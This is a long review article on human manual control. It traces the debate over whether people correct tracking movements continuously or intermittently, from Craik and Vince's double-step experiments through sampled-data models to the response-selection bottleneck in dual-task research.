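# Intermittent Control and the Psychological Refractory Period: How Often People Can Correct a Changing Process

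## Tracking tasks, feedback delay and the double-step experiment

In a tracking task, a person uses a joystick to try to keep a dot on a screen lined up with a moving target. Researchers use these tasks to study how people steer, aim and balance things. There are two competing accounts of what the person does. Under continuous control, the person adjusts the action at every moment, using visual information that is a fraction of a second old. Under intermittent control, the person uses feedback only at separate moments and carries out a planned action in between. A correction, meaning a new control action chosen in response to new information, can then come only at one of those moments. If the intermittent account is right, people need a minimum interval between corrections, and they respond to a change during that interval only after the interval ends.

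Engineering research on the subject grew out of the Second World War. *Fuzzy Control Strategies in Human Operator and Sport Modeling* (2009) recounts that control engineers needed models of human performance in tasks such as tracking with anti-aircraft guns, and that they described the gunner with the same mathematics as a machine. Psychologists studying reaction times found that people respond more slowly to a stimulus that closely follows another, and named this slowing the psychological refractory period (PRP). Researchers dispute whether the same slowing applies to continuous hand movements.

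### Feedback, system order and delay

Van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues (2013) describe the simplest form of the joystick task in *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*. Thirteen people sat half a metre from an oscilloscope and moved a joystick left and right. One dot showed the object they controlled, and a second dot, a centimetre above it, showed the target.

Feedback is information about an action's result that then changes the action. The person sees a gap between the dots, moves the stick, sees the new gap and moves again. Engineers call this circuit a closed loop. A movement is open loop, or ballistic, when nothing the person sees or feels alters it on the way. Throwing is the usual example. An open-loop action can still be skilled and varied. A well-practised signature, for instance, has a complicated shape, but the writer can plan much of it in advance.

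The task's difficulty depends on what the stick sets, which engineers call the system order. In a zero-order system the stick sets the dot's position, roughly as a computer mouse does, and the person has nothing left to do once the dot reaches the target. In a first-order system the stick sets velocity, so the dot drifts for as long as the stick is off centre. In a second-order system the stick sets acceleration. To move the dot to a new place and stop it there, the person has to push one way and then the other, while keeping track of both the dot's position and its velocity. Van de Kamp and colleagues also used an unstable second-order system, a simulated inverted pendulum that falls about as fast as a standing adult would. Its time constant was 0.92 seconds, the time in which an uncorrected error grows about 2.7-fold.

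People take time to start responding to an error. Loram, Lakie and Gawthrop (2009), in *Visual control of stable and unstable loads*, measured this delay in six tasks in which people used vision and one hand to steady an object against random disturbances. The delay averaged 124 milliseconds for first-order objects and 220 milliseconds for second-order ones. It was no shorter when the object was unstable, although an unstable object requires a quicker response. Given the pendulum's time constant, an error grows by about a quarter in 220 milliseconds.

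Delay limits bandwidth, the highest frequency of change that a controller can follow or counteract. Suppose that a disturbance swings the dot from side to side in a first-order system, and the person responds only to the error on the screen, with no prediction. The dot's position lags the stick by a quarter of a cycle, because position builds up from velocity. If the person's delay adds another quarter, the correction arrives half a cycle late, when the error has changed sign, and makes the error worse. A delay of *d* seconds equals a quarter of a cycle at a frequency of 1/(4*d*), which for 124 milliseconds is 2 cycles per second (2 Hz). A pure second-order system lags by half a cycle even without the person's delay. Responding to the dot's velocity can recover at most a quarter of a cycle, so with a delay of 220 milliseconds the limit is about 1.1 Hz.

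In *Intermittent Control in Man and Machine*, Gawthrop, Gollee and Loram (2014) state that people's control can typically follow unpredicted signals only up to 1 to 2 Hz. Some researchers have read this low limit as a sign that people sample the world at intervals. It is weak evidence, because Gawthrop and colleagues favour intermittent control but accept that a continuous controller with suitable settings and some added noise can reproduce the same limit.

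### What the person can see

These ceilings apply to changes the person cannot foresee. Rabiee, Mousavi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior*, asked 44 people to make an object follow an unpredictable target with a small steering wheel. The object responded sluggishly, and the target moved at frequencies up to 0.5 Hz. By the fortieth trial, people who saw only the target's present position had an average error 6% smaller than if they had left the wheel alone. The error was 49% smaller for people who could see the target's path half a second ahead, and 57% smaller for those who could see it a full second ahead. Accurate tracking can therefore depend heavily on planning ahead, so a researcher who wants to study feedback has to make the target unpredictable.

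In pursuit tracking the screen shows the target and the controlled object separately, as in the two-dot task, while in compensatory tracking it shows only the error between them. *Visuo-manual tracking* (Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues, 2017) used a compensatory task in which participants tried to hold a single dot at the centre of the screen while a disturbance made of 100 frequencies moved it. A person who sees only the error cannot tell directly whether a change in it came from outside or from their own hand. A pursuit display lets them distinguish the two and respond to the target's movement without waiting for an error to build up, which Rabiee and colleagues call feedforward.

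Most standard engineering models come from compensatory tasks. They are linear time-invariant (LTI) models, in which the output is proportional to the input and the delay and gains never change. *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* (2019) points out that the most common of them, the crossover model, holds only for compensatory displays, because showing the target separately lets people use many different strategies. So a good linear fit to compensatory tracking is poor evidence of what people do when the target is shown separately.

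### Reflexes and voluntary control

The body has more than one feedback loop. Reflexes that hold a joint at its angle act within 40 to 100 milliseconds, according to van de Kamp and colleagues, and their timing varies little. The nervous system can change how strongly these reflexes respond and how large a disturbance must be to trigger them, but not much else. The voluntary loop takes more than 120 milliseconds and its timing varies more, but it lets a person choose when to act and in which direction.

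The dispute between continuous and intermittent control concerns the voluntary loop. Researchers who think people correct at intervals generally don't claim that reflexes work this way. Van de Kamp and colleagues suggest that continuous mechanisms operate inside a slower, intermittent one. *Intermittent Active Inference* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with fast reflexes below the cortex and slower intermittent loops that pass through it. Evidence that a muscle responds to a stretch at any moment therefore doesn't settle whether voluntary control is continuous, even in a task that also needs voluntary control, such as standing upright.

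### Why smooth movement does not settle the question

A recording of the hand may not show separate corrections. Muscles build up force gradually and limbs have mass, so a series of distinct commands can produce one flowing movement. The controlled object smooths this movement further. If the stick sets velocity, a sudden shift of the stick appears in the dot's path only as a bend. If the stick sets acceleration, the same shift changes the curvature of the path, which is very hard to see.

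Researchers also smooth a recording when they filter out its noise. *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (2018) reconstructs drivers' steering as a series of stepwise adjustments. The raw data give this idea some support, since the wheel angle stayed constant in 46% of the time steps when drivers followed a circle and in 91% when they kept to a lane. But heavier filtering left fewer adjustments in the reconstruction.

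Intermittent control does not require jerky commands. In the model that Gawthrop and colleagues describe, the controller computes a command that keeps changing between one use of feedback and the next. If the prediction behind that command was good, the next command starts close to where the last one ended. Jerkiness does not show that control is intermittent either, because noise in a continuous controller can also produce it.

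Fitting models to the whole record has the same problem. Gawthrop and colleagues fitted a continuous and an intermittent controller to data from one person balancing the unstable second-order system. The continuous controller needed a delay of 180 milliseconds. The intermittent one needed a delay of 95 milliseconds and an open-loop interval, the time between two uses of feedback, of 170 milliseconds. A disturbance that arrives at a random point in that interval waits 85 milliseconds on average, which brings the average total delay to 180 milliseconds as well. The two controllers were indistinguishable up to about 2 to 3 Hz, and neither fitted the data well above that range. Gawthrop and colleagues call this resemblance masquerading. Decades of good fits by continuous models therefore do not rule out intermittent control, and a good fit by an intermittent model to this kind of data would not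 establish it either.

### The double-step experiment

The timing of responses to events that fall close together distinguishes the two accounts. In the double-step experiment, the target jumps twice, and the researcher varies the gap between the jumps, called the inter-step interval (ISI). The researcher measures the reaction time to each jump (RT1 and RT2) from the moment of that jump. The psychologists Craik and Vince used such paired jumps in the 1940s and found that the second response came late.

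The jumps must be unpredictable, because a person who knows what is coming can prepare both responses as one. Van de Kamp and colleagues told participants only that the target would jump now and then. The second jump either reversed the first or continued in the same direction, and the interval between jumps varied from 50 milliseconds to 1 second for the zero-order system and from 150 milliseconds to 4 seconds for the second-order ones. The two longest intervals for each system gave people time to recover fully from the first jump, so they served as a baseline.

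By definition, an LTI controller's response to two jumps is the sum of its responses to each. Each response starts after the same delay *d*, so RT1 and RT2 both equal *d*, whatever the interval between the jumps.

A refractory controller behaves differently. The first jump finds the person ready, so RT1 is *d* here too. The response then runs open loop for a time *T*. A second jump within that time has to wait for the remainder, and RT2 becomes *d* + (*T* − ISI). Once the interval reaches *T* there is nothing left to wait for, and RT2 falls back to *d*. van de Kamp and colleagues simulated a controller with a delay of 140 milliseconds and an open-loop interval of 350. With those values the two rules give:

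| Interval between jumps (ms) | RT1, both controllers (ms) | RT2, LTI (ms) | RT2, refractory (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 140 | 140 | 440 |
| 100 | 140 | 140 | 390 |
| 200 | 140 | 140 | 290 |
| 300 | 140 | 140 | 190 |
| 350 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 500 | 140 | 140 | 140 |

In the refractory column, every millisecond taken off the interval adds a millisecond to RT2, so a plot of RT2 against the interval has a slope of −1. Real data need not show that slope even if people are refractory. In the simulations, the slope flattened to −0.5 when a controller also started corrections without a jump to prompt them, as often as it could. At very short intervals, a person may take in both jumps together and make a single response, in which case RT2 stops rising. The refractory duration, which is the longest interval at which RT2 still exceeds RT1, is a more reliable sign of refractoriness. For the second-order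 systems, the intervals tested were 100 milliseconds apart in the relevant range, so the estimate of this duration cannot be much finer than that.

Smoothing also makes it hard to tell when a new response begins, because the hand is already moving. Loram, van de Kamp and colleagues (2012) addressed this problem in *Identification of intermittent control in man and machine*. Their method fits one linear model to the whole record, then shifts each jump of the target in time until the model's output best matches the person's. The size of the shift is the reaction time for that jump. If the person has a single fixed delay, the same shift suits every jump, and adjusting them separately does not improve the fit. On simulated data, where the researchers knew which controller had produced the record, the method reliably distinguished continuous from intermittent control. van de Kamp, Gawthrop and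 colleagues (2013), in *Interfacing sensory input with motor output*, later applied it to the whole body. Eight people stood with their feet still and swayed so that a marker on the head followed a target that jumped by the equivalent of 2 centimetres.

The test can refute refractoriness more firmly than it can confirm it. If RT2 equalled RT1 at every interval, in an experiment precise enough to detect a difference, the result would largely refute the claim that people are refractory in that task. A late second response rules out any controller with a fixed delay and fixed gains. However, a continuous controller could use feedback throughout and still produce a long RT2 if its delay grew briefly after each jump. van de Kamp and colleagues found late second responses during sustained control, but concede that they cannot formally exclude explanations they did not model.

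## Craik's proposal that people correct in separate actions

In 1931 the psychologist C. W. Telford reported that people respond late to a signal that closely follows another. According to Gaines (1969), in *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, the effect appeared when the two signals came within about half a second of each other. Telford called it a refractory phase, a term from the physiology of nerves. A nerve cell that has just fired cannot fire again for about a thousandth of a second, however strong the stimulus. The analogy is loose because the nerve's pause is hundreds of times shorter than Telford's, too short to cause the slowing directly. Also, a stimulus that reaches the nerve during its pause produces no impulse, whereas a person still responds to the second signal, but late.

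### Craik's intermittent servo

Kenneth Craik reached a similar idea through wartime work on gunnery. In 1939, psychologists at Cambridge University began working on the design of equipment for aircraft and armoured vehicles, according to Roscoe's *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997). Craik, Margaret Vince and W. E. Hick studied manual control there. Craik died in 1945, and his two papers on the human operator in control systems appeared in 1947 and 1948.

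Craik compared the operator to a servo, a machine that acts on the difference between where something is and where it should be. Most servos do this continuously. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, describes another type, which measures the error at intervals and corrects in proportion to it each time. Craik thought people worked in this intermittent way. As van de Kamp and colleagues summarize it, a person plans an action from what they currently see, carries it out open loop, observes the result and only then plans the next one. Craik and Vince put the rate at two to three actions a second.

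The rate came partly from tracking records. Fitts reviewed those of Craik, Vince, Hick and others, and found that people who tracked a target in one dimension usually made about two separate responses a second. Robert Woodworth had already found a half-second interval in 1899, when he asked people to make repeated aimed movements with their eyes open and closed. When they had less than half a second for each movement, they were about as accurate with their eyes closed as with them open. Woodworth concluded that vision helps mainly through small corrections late in a movement, and that people have no time for these corrections when they make more than two movements a second. Vince repeated the study with similar results. Her participants' errors were below 1% when they had more than 0.6 seconds for each movement, and rose to 7–10% at the fastest rates.

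These results are good evidence that visual correction takes time, but not that people correct in separate actions. A continuous controller with a long delay would also gain little from vision during a quick movement. It could also produce the rhythm of two responses a second, because a continuous controller that responds too strongly to an old error will swing from side to side. If a person sets the hand's velocity in proportion to the error they saw 250 milliseconds earlier, the swinging tends to build up at 1 Hz, the frequency at which that delay lasts a quarter of a cycle. The hand moves once in each direction per cycle, so the record would show two apparent corrections a second.

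### Why Craik placed the cause in the brain

Craik thought the limit lay in central processing, not in the muscles or the senses. He suggested that the brain computes a single response and then releases it. A new signal that arrived in the meantime would disturb the computation unless something blocked it.

The muscles are an unlikely cause because they can work much faster than twice a second. Fitts gives about ten a second as the highest rate at which people can tap or make other repetitive movements. People can plan a run of taps in advance, so the muscles can evidently reverse direction quickly when no new decision is necessary. The senses are also an unlikely cause. The eyes start to move towards a target about 0.2 seconds after it appears. Later double-stimulus research, which van de Kamp and colleagues review, also found that the second response was delayed even when people saw one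 signal and heard the other. A limit in the eye alone is therefore very hard to defend, though this result does not show which central process is responsible.

Craik also tested how soon people could change a movement by feel. They learned to push a lever quickly against a stiff spring, and he then altered the spring's tension between movements so that their usual push would go too far or not far enough. People changed their usual pattern about 0.15 seconds after the start of a movement. Vince obtained 0.16 seconds in a similar experiment. Hick doubted these short times, and showed that the limb's inertia and elasticity matter whenever a person has to increase the force. But if the times are roughly right, a person can adjust by feel a movement that lasts a third of a second before it ends. Craik's open-loop actions would then be open loop with respect to vision, but not to every kind of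 feedback.

Craik called these actions "ballistic movements", which caused some confusion because some physiologists used "ballistic" for a movement in which the muscles give a short burst of force, go slack while the limb coasts, and then give another burst to stop it. Taylor and Birmingham looked for such bursts in 1948 by recording the acceleration of a long control lever as people corrected sudden jumps of a spot of light. Fitts reports that they found none, and that the force on the lever varied continuously. This is evidence against bursts separated by coasting, but Craik's proposal doesn't require them, because a planned action can be smooth.

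### Prediction and smooth tracking

Skilled tracking often looks smooth even though, in Craik's account, people correct in separate actions. He argued that people can usually predict what they will have to do, so each new correction only has to make a small change.

Strong evidence that people predict comes from Ellson and Gray, who asked people to follow a target that moved back and forth in a sine wave. According to Fitts, people matched its frequency and size up to about three or four cycles a second, and lagged only slightly at two or three. With a reaction time of 250 milliseconds, a person who only reacted to the target at two cycles a second would be half a cycle behind, and would move left whenever the target moved right. The participants must have learned the pattern and produced it ahead of time.

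Ellson, Hill and Gray found another source of smoothness. Once people had nearly eliminated the error, they often moved the handle at roughly the target's speed. A single correction can therefore set a speed as well as a position, and the hand can hold that speed until the next correction. However, a person who matched the target's speed continuously would produce much the same record.

Craik's proposal is hard to test with ordinary tracking. Jerky tracking supports it, but smooth tracking doesn't count against it, because it can always be attributed to good prediction. A test therefore needs events that people can't foresee. Young and Stark (1965), in *Biological Control Systems*, describe a clear case in which a target jumped away and then back. When people knew that every jump would be brief, they made one quick out-and-back movement. When the length of the jump varied unpredictably, they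 responded to the outward jump after the usual 150 to 250 milliseconds, but in Young and Stark's example, they took 400 milliseconds to respond to a very early return.

### Vince's paired jumps

Vince had already carried out the main experiment of this kind, which she published in 1948. Her participants followed a track that stepped to one side and then back, with 0.05 to 1.6 seconds between the steps. Reaction times to the first step were between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds or so. Fitts gives these average times for the second:

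| Interval between steps (s) | RT2 (s) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.32 |

The second response was clearly late when the steps were 0.3 seconds apart or less, and was almost back to its normal speed at longer intervals. The delay therefore affected steps that came within about one reaction time of each other. Van de Kamp and colleagues say that Vince found delays of 200 to 500 milliseconds. That range fits the whole RT2 better than it fits the extra time, which was about 220 milliseconds at the shortest interval and about 110 milliseconds at an interval of 0.3 seconds.

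The times don't follow the simple refractory rule closely. As the interval grew by 250 milliseconds, from 0.05 to 0.3 seconds, RT2 fell by 110 milliseconds. The slope was therefore about −0.4, but under the rule it would be −1.

Part of the reason may be that the averages combine different kinds of response. *Human Manual Control*, a later review, includes a reanalysis of Vince's records. In many pairs, the first movement was less than three quarters of the correct size, often because the person hadn't started it before the track stepped back. The gap between RT1 and RT2 was smaller in those pairs than in pairs where the first movement was about the right size. *Human Manual Control* concludes that refractoriness explains only part of the difference between the two reaction times at short intervals.

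Fitts also questioned how to decide when the second response begins. Vince timed it from the moment the hand started to move in the new direction, but a person may begin to brake well before the hand reverses. Timing the response from the first departure from a normal movement would give a shorter RT2. In unpublished acceleration records by Warrick, the force pattern of the first response stayed unchanged for at least a tenth of a second, no matter when the second stimulus came. Fitts accepted that refractoriness was real for stimuli less than a tenth of a second apart, but called the data scanty. A tenth of a second is only a third of the period that Vince's times suggest, so even in 1949 researchers agreed more that the effect existed than on how long it lasted.

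### Hick's definition and Tustin's gun turret

In a 1948 paper on pursuit tracking, Hick suggested that "discontinuous" need not imply sudden changes. In a passage that Young and Stark quote, he wrote that a record could count as discontinuous if different continuous functions described different stretches of it, for example "periods of constancy interspersed with periods of change". This definition suits Craik's proposal, but almost any record meets it if divided into enough smooth pieces. Calling a record discontinuous in this sense is therefore informative only if something independent of the record determines where the pieces begin.

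The engineer Arnold Tustin produced a record that fits Hick's example well, although he used it for a different purpose. His operators sat in a powered gun turret and followed a moving target with handles that set the turret's speed, which makes it a first-order task. The target's motion combined three frequencies so that the operators would not notice it repeating. Tustin accepted that people behave irregularly, but looked for the linear law that came nearest to their behaviour. For handle position *h* and aiming error *e*, he arrived at

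d*h*/d*t* = *K*(*T* d*e*/d*t* + *e*),

where the error on the right is the one that existed a reaction time earlier. *K* sets how strongly the operator responds, and *T* sets how much weight the error's rate of change gets relative to its size. Whatever the law failed to explain became the remnant, which Tustin treated as random disturbance.

The law had real support. When a stretch of target motion was repeated, the operator moved the handle in much the same way, even though the errors on the screen included the operator's own random variations. But *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* reprints one of Tustin's handle records, and much of the record consists of plateaus where the handle does not move. Under Tustin's law, the handle stops only when *T* d*e*/d*t* and *e* cancel exactly. For it to stay still, the error would have to shrink along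 one particular exponential curve for the whole plateau. That should hardly ever happen with a target whose speed keeps changing, so the plateaus must belong mostly to the remnant.

Craik's account would lead us to expect plateaus in this task, since an operator can choose a turret speed, hold it and then choose another. But an operator who watched the error continuously and ignored small errors would also produce plateaus, as would friction in the handle.

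Gaines shows how a linear model can fit a person's tracking even when the person moves in separate steps. He recorded a person tracking a sine wave with a period of ten seconds. The person visibly made separate movements, but these added up to a wave of the target's frequency, and by Gaines's reasoning nearly all of the output's energy lay at that frequency. A linear model would therefore fit the output well. When the controlled object became more sluggish, the same person made large, rapid movements that a linear model would fit badly. Gaines thought it plausible that the person's strategy had not changed, since the two records were only seconds apart.

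### Sampled-data models

In the 1950s engineers began to model the intermittent servo with sampled-data theory, which describes controllers that read their input only at certain moments. Gaines credits the first such model of a human operator to North, who in 1952 rewrote Tustin's law in discrete time steps. Ward's 1958 model sampled the error every half second, close to Craik's rate, but Young and Stark judged that it matched human tracking poorly.

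George Bekey's 1962 model did better. In it, a sampler reads the error at regular intervals. A hold circuit fills the gap until the next reading by extending the straight line through the last two, so its output keeps changing between samples. A lag represents the muscles. Bekey's evidence for sampling was a small peak at about 1.5 Hz in the power spectrum of people's tracking. A linear controller can't put out frequencies absent from its input, but a sampled controller can, and it tends to produce a peak at half its sampling frequency. A peak at 1.5 Hz therefore implies three samples a second, or one every 0.33 seconds. With that interval, Bekey's model matched people's output about as well as a continuous model at low frequencies, and only Bekey's reproduced the peak.

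This was weaker support than it seemed. Bekey chose the sampling interval to put the peak in the right place, so the match in position did not test the model. The fit also required a reaction delay of −0.06 seconds, which would mean responding before the error appeared. Young and Stark suggested that this was because people see the target's speed directly, while the hold circuit has to work it out from two old readings. They were more worried about the peak itself, because a large study by McRuer, Krendel and Graham, then in preparation, had found no significant steady peak. Young and Stark wrote that if the peak turned out to be a product of the earlier researchers' methods, sampled-data models would lose one of their main experimental foundations.

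A good fit did not establish the interval either. Lange's 1965 model sampled every 150 milliseconds, less than half of Bekey's interval. Gaines reports that the model's output correlated with the operator's at 0.98 to 0.99, and its tracking errors with the operator's at 0.8 to 0.9. The error is the more demanding comparison because any controller that follows the target well will produce an output close to the operator's.

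### Whether the hand samples at fixed times

The early models mostly assumed a clock that ran at a constant rate whatever the target did. If the target can jump at any point between two ticks, the person would have to wait anywhere from almost no time to nearly a whole interval for the next tick, so reaction times would spread evenly over a range as wide as the interval. Young and Stark report that they instead cluster around an average of about a quarter of a second. The jump itself therefore seems to start the process when the person is ready and waiting. Gaines agreed that constant-rate sampling did not fit the data, and observed that engineers used it because the mathematics for it already existed.

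Navas, who published on the question with Lawrence Stark in 1968, had tested other possibilities in experiments that Young and Stark describe. In one, the equipment moved the target along with the participant's response, so that the error on the screen never shrank. The participants moved in fairly regular steps that began about 0.4 seconds apart, whereas a continuous controller that kept adding to its output would have moved steadily.

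In another experiment, people followed a target that set off at a constant speed they could not predict. They moved in steps, at about 2.5 a second, and the rate was nearly the same for slow and fast targets. If they had waited for the error to reach a fixed size, they would have stepped more often with faster targets, because the error would have grown more quickly. The result suggests that time, rather than the size of the error, limited how often they made corrections, at least in this task. When the target's motion was predictable, Navas found little sign of steps, as Craik would have expected.

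However, the steps depended on the joystick, to which Navas had added considerable friction and inertia. With a stick held mainly by a spring, people moved smoothly between their sudden corrections, often at constant speed. Young and Stark therefore rejected Navas's conclusion that the hand has no means of following a target's velocity. Gydikov (1967) also found that the apparent sampling frequency of the hand changed with inertia and muscle tone. A fixed clock in the brain would not easily explain a rate that depends on the load, but a refractory process of varying length could.

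The models also differed in where they placed the sampling. Bekey put it immediately after the person sees the error, while Navas put it at the motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive the muscles. In Navas's model, a large enough error starts the process. The nervous system then briefly suspends the feedback that holds the arm in place so that a new command can move it. This mechanism is very different from Craik's central computation, and both placements could produce similar steps in the hand's movement.

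### Extending the idea to sustained control

Vince's experiment and the later work with brief jumps give good evidence that a second response is delayed when people follow separate, unpredictable steps. Craik also claimed that the same process continues when a person steers or aims without a break, and that prediction hides it. None of the early experiments measured a refractory period during such continuous control. Researchers inferred one from the rhythm of the records, plateaus, and peaks in the frequency spectrum, all of which have other possible causes.

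Fitts thought that the two situations might really differ. Someone learning a skill may act intermittently, responding, waiting to see the result and then responding again. Fitts suggested that once the skill becomes habitual, behaviour may be "continuous or nearly so". If so, unfamiliar and surprising tasks would make people seem more intermittent than they usually are. In 1965 Young and Stark disagreed, calling some form of discrete processing undeniable, although they admitted that in many practical tasks a sampled model's output was very hard to tell from a continuous model's.

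Researchers continued to disagree about whether this control is intermittent or continuous. In *Intermittency in Human Manual Tracking Tasks*, Miall and colleagues (1993) confirmed Craik's observation that people tracking a visual target behave like an intermittent servo, but warned that continuous mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Twenty years later, van de Kamp and colleagues wrote that no one had yet formally identified substantial refractoriness in sustained control.

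## Why a second response waits for the first

After Vince, many researchers studied the PRP with two separate tasks instead of two jumps of one target. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low, and a moment later sees a coloured square and presses the key for that colour. The researcher varies the interval between the two stimuli, called the stimulus onset asynchrony. As with Vince's jumps, RT2 rises when the interval is short, while RT1 usually changes little.

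Yue, Newton and Marois (2025) point out in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* that the second response is late even when the two tasks use different senses and different muscles. With separate tasks, researchers also don't have to decide when a new movement begins in a hand that is already moving. But these experiments are less like steering or aiming, because a second correction in tracking usually changes or replaces the first, whereas a person doing two tasks has to give both responses, usually in a set order.

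### The single channel and the response-selection bottleneck

In 1952 A. T. Welford reviewed the early experiments and proposed that the brain has a single decision channel that handles one signal at a time. Information about a second signal waits in a store until the channel is free. In this account the second response is late because the brain is still busy with the first signal, not because it is recovering as a nerve cell does after firing.

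In a 1994 review, Harold Pashler located the limit more exactly by dividing each task into three stages. In perception the person identifies the stimulus, in response selection they choose the response that goes with it, and in execution they make the movement. Perception and execution can overlap with any stage of the other task, but *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* states that a person can start selecting the second response only after selecting the first. Researchers call this limit the response-selection bottleneck.

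Pashler also thought that the limit was hard to train away. He wrote in 1992 that "thousands of trials of practice do not generally abolish the interference" (quoted in Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001, *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*).

### Calculating the wait

The bottleneck account gives an exact prediction for RT2. Call the lengths of the three stages *P*, *S* and *E*, with a 1 or a 2 for the task. The person finishes selecting the first response at *P*1 + *S*1, counted from the first stimulus. They finish identifying the second stimulus at ISI + *P*2. The second selection then has to wait for

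*W* = *P*1 + *S*1 − *P*2 − ISI,

or not at all if that number is negative. RT2 is the sum of the second task's own stages and the wait, *P*2 + *W* + *S*2 + *E*2. As long as there is a wait, *P*2 cancels out, which leaves

RT2 = *P*1 + *S*1 + *S*2 + *E*2 − ISI.

Each millisecond taken off the interval therefore adds a millisecond to RT2.

Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 100 milliseconds, selection 150 and execution 100. Either response alone takes 350 milliseconds. With two stimuli the person finishes the first selection at 250 milliseconds, and the rest follows:

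| Interval (ms) | Second stimulus identified at (ms) | Wait (ms) | RT1 (ms) | RT2 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| 50 | 150 | 100 | 350 | 450 |
| 100 | 200 | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| 150 | 250 | 0 | 350 | 350 |
| 300 | 400 | 0 | 350 | 350 |

This has the same form as the refractory rule for tracking, RT2 = *d* + (*T* − ISI), with the selection time of 150 milliseconds in place of the open-loop interval *T*. But the two accounts disagree about when the person becomes free. Craik's operator carries out an action and looks at the result before planning the next one. Under the bottleneck account, the person is free at 250 milliseconds, 100 milliseconds before the first movement starts, so the response to a stimulus that arrives after that movement has begun should not be delayed. If people tracking a target respond late to a jump that comes after their first correction has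 begun, response selection cannot be the whole cause of the delay.

Average data should not follow the −1 slope at every interval. Sigman and Dehaene's *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* describes a central stage that lasts a few hundred milliseconds and varies a great deal. At an intermediate interval, the second response therefore waits only on trials where the first selection is slow. The slope of the average at that interval is minus the share of trials with a wait, so if 40% of trials have one, the slope is −0.4. Vince's average slope is also −0.4, so its shallowness does not count against a bottleneck. The slope is a strong test only at very short intervals, where nearly every trial should have a wait.

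### Finding the stage that cannot overlap

A researcher can look for the bottleneck by making one stage of one task longer. A faint stimulus lengthens perception, for example, and a confusing rule for which key goes with which colour lengthens selection. In the example above, adding 50 milliseconds to each stage in turn has these effects:

| Stage lengthened by 50 ms | RT1 (ms) | RT2 at a 50 ms interval | RT2 at a 300 ms interval |
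|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 450 | 350 |
| First perception | 400 | 500 | 350 |
| First selection | 400 | 500 | 350 |
| First execution | 400 | 450 | 350 |
| Second perception | 350 | 450 | 400 |
| Second selection | 350 | 500 | 400 |
| Second execution | 350 | 500 | 400 |

The row for the second perception stands out because a faint second stimulus slows the response by 50 milliseconds when the tasks are well apart, but adds no delay when they are close together, since the person would have spent that time waiting anyway. A harder second selection slows the response by the full 50 milliseconds at either interval. So a change to the second task that adds no delay at short intervals affects a stage before the bottleneck, and a change that adds the same delay at every interval affects the bottleneck or a later stage.

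Changes to the first task also help identify which stage makes the second response wait. At short intervals, extra time in first-task perception or selection carries over into RT2, but extra time in execution does not, because the person is already free for the second task by then. Selection is the only stage where extra time both carries over into RT2 from the first task and adds in full to RT2 when it occurs in the second.

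Sigman and Dehaene applied this reasoning to a task in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than a reference number. *The Bottleneck of Central Processing* (2005) summarizes their model, in which the bottleneck is a central stage between early sensory processing and the motor response that causes much of the variation in response time. They found that the distance between the two numbers affected this stage.

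"Response selection" may be too narrow a name for the limit. *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding* reports interference between choosing a key press and memorizing spoken material, although memorizing requires no immediate movement. There may also be a second bottleneck when people start a response. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* (Szameitat, Vanloo and Müller, 2016) reanalysed two brain-scanning studies with 33 participants and found that interference in both selecting and starting a response involved the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the front of the brain.

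Some responses may avoid the bottleneck. Schumacher and colleagues say that eye movements towards a target may need no response selection, and cite a proposal that some highly natural pairings of stimulus and response bypass the central stage through a "privileged loop". In tracking, pushing a stick in the direction a target has just jumped is also a natural pairing. The two-task experiments mostly used arbitrary rules, such as saying a particular word for each tone, so a bottleneck in those tasks does not mean there is one in tracking.

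### An early brain-imaging test

Dux, Ivanoff and colleagues (2006), in *Isolation of a central bottleneck of information processing with time-resolved FMRI*, looked for the bottleneck in the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by several seconds. This makes its timing poor, but researchers can recover some of it by sampling the same process many times. Dux and colleagues had people do two tasks with the stimuli either 300 or 1,560 milliseconds apart, according to *Dissociated modulations of multivoxel activation patterns*. The tasks should interfere only at the short interval. The time course of activity in a region that forms the bottleneck should therefore change with the interval, in step with the time people need for the two tasks.

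The back part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, and possibly an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, behaved in this way. Dux and colleagues concluded that these regions cannot process two decisions at once.

The inference is uncertain because the scans recorded how active a region was but not which task it was processing. A late peak could mean that the region processed the tasks one after the other, or that it processed both at once but more slowly. The delay in the prefrontal peak was also slight, according to *The Brain's Router*, which presents a network model of serial processing. The same paper reports stronger evidence from later recordings of the brain's electrical activity, in which a late wave was delayed by about as much as the second response.

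An earlier fMRI study, *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Provides New Constraints on Theories* (2004), found that the second response came about 500 milliseconds late when two tasks were within 100 milliseconds of each other, yet activity in regions thought to handle executive control hardly increased. A simple queue can explain this, because the person makes the same two selections whether the stimuli are close together or far apart, and only the timing changes. The result is harder to reconcile with any theory in which keeping overlapping tasks in order takes a lot of additional mental effort.

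### Capacity shared between the tasks

David Navon and Jeff Miller, and later Michael Tombu and Pierre Jolicoeur, argued that the central stage need not take tasks one at a time, because a person can divide their limited capacity for central processing. *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* describes how, on this view, both selections can proceed in parallel, but more slowly because each has only part of the capacity.

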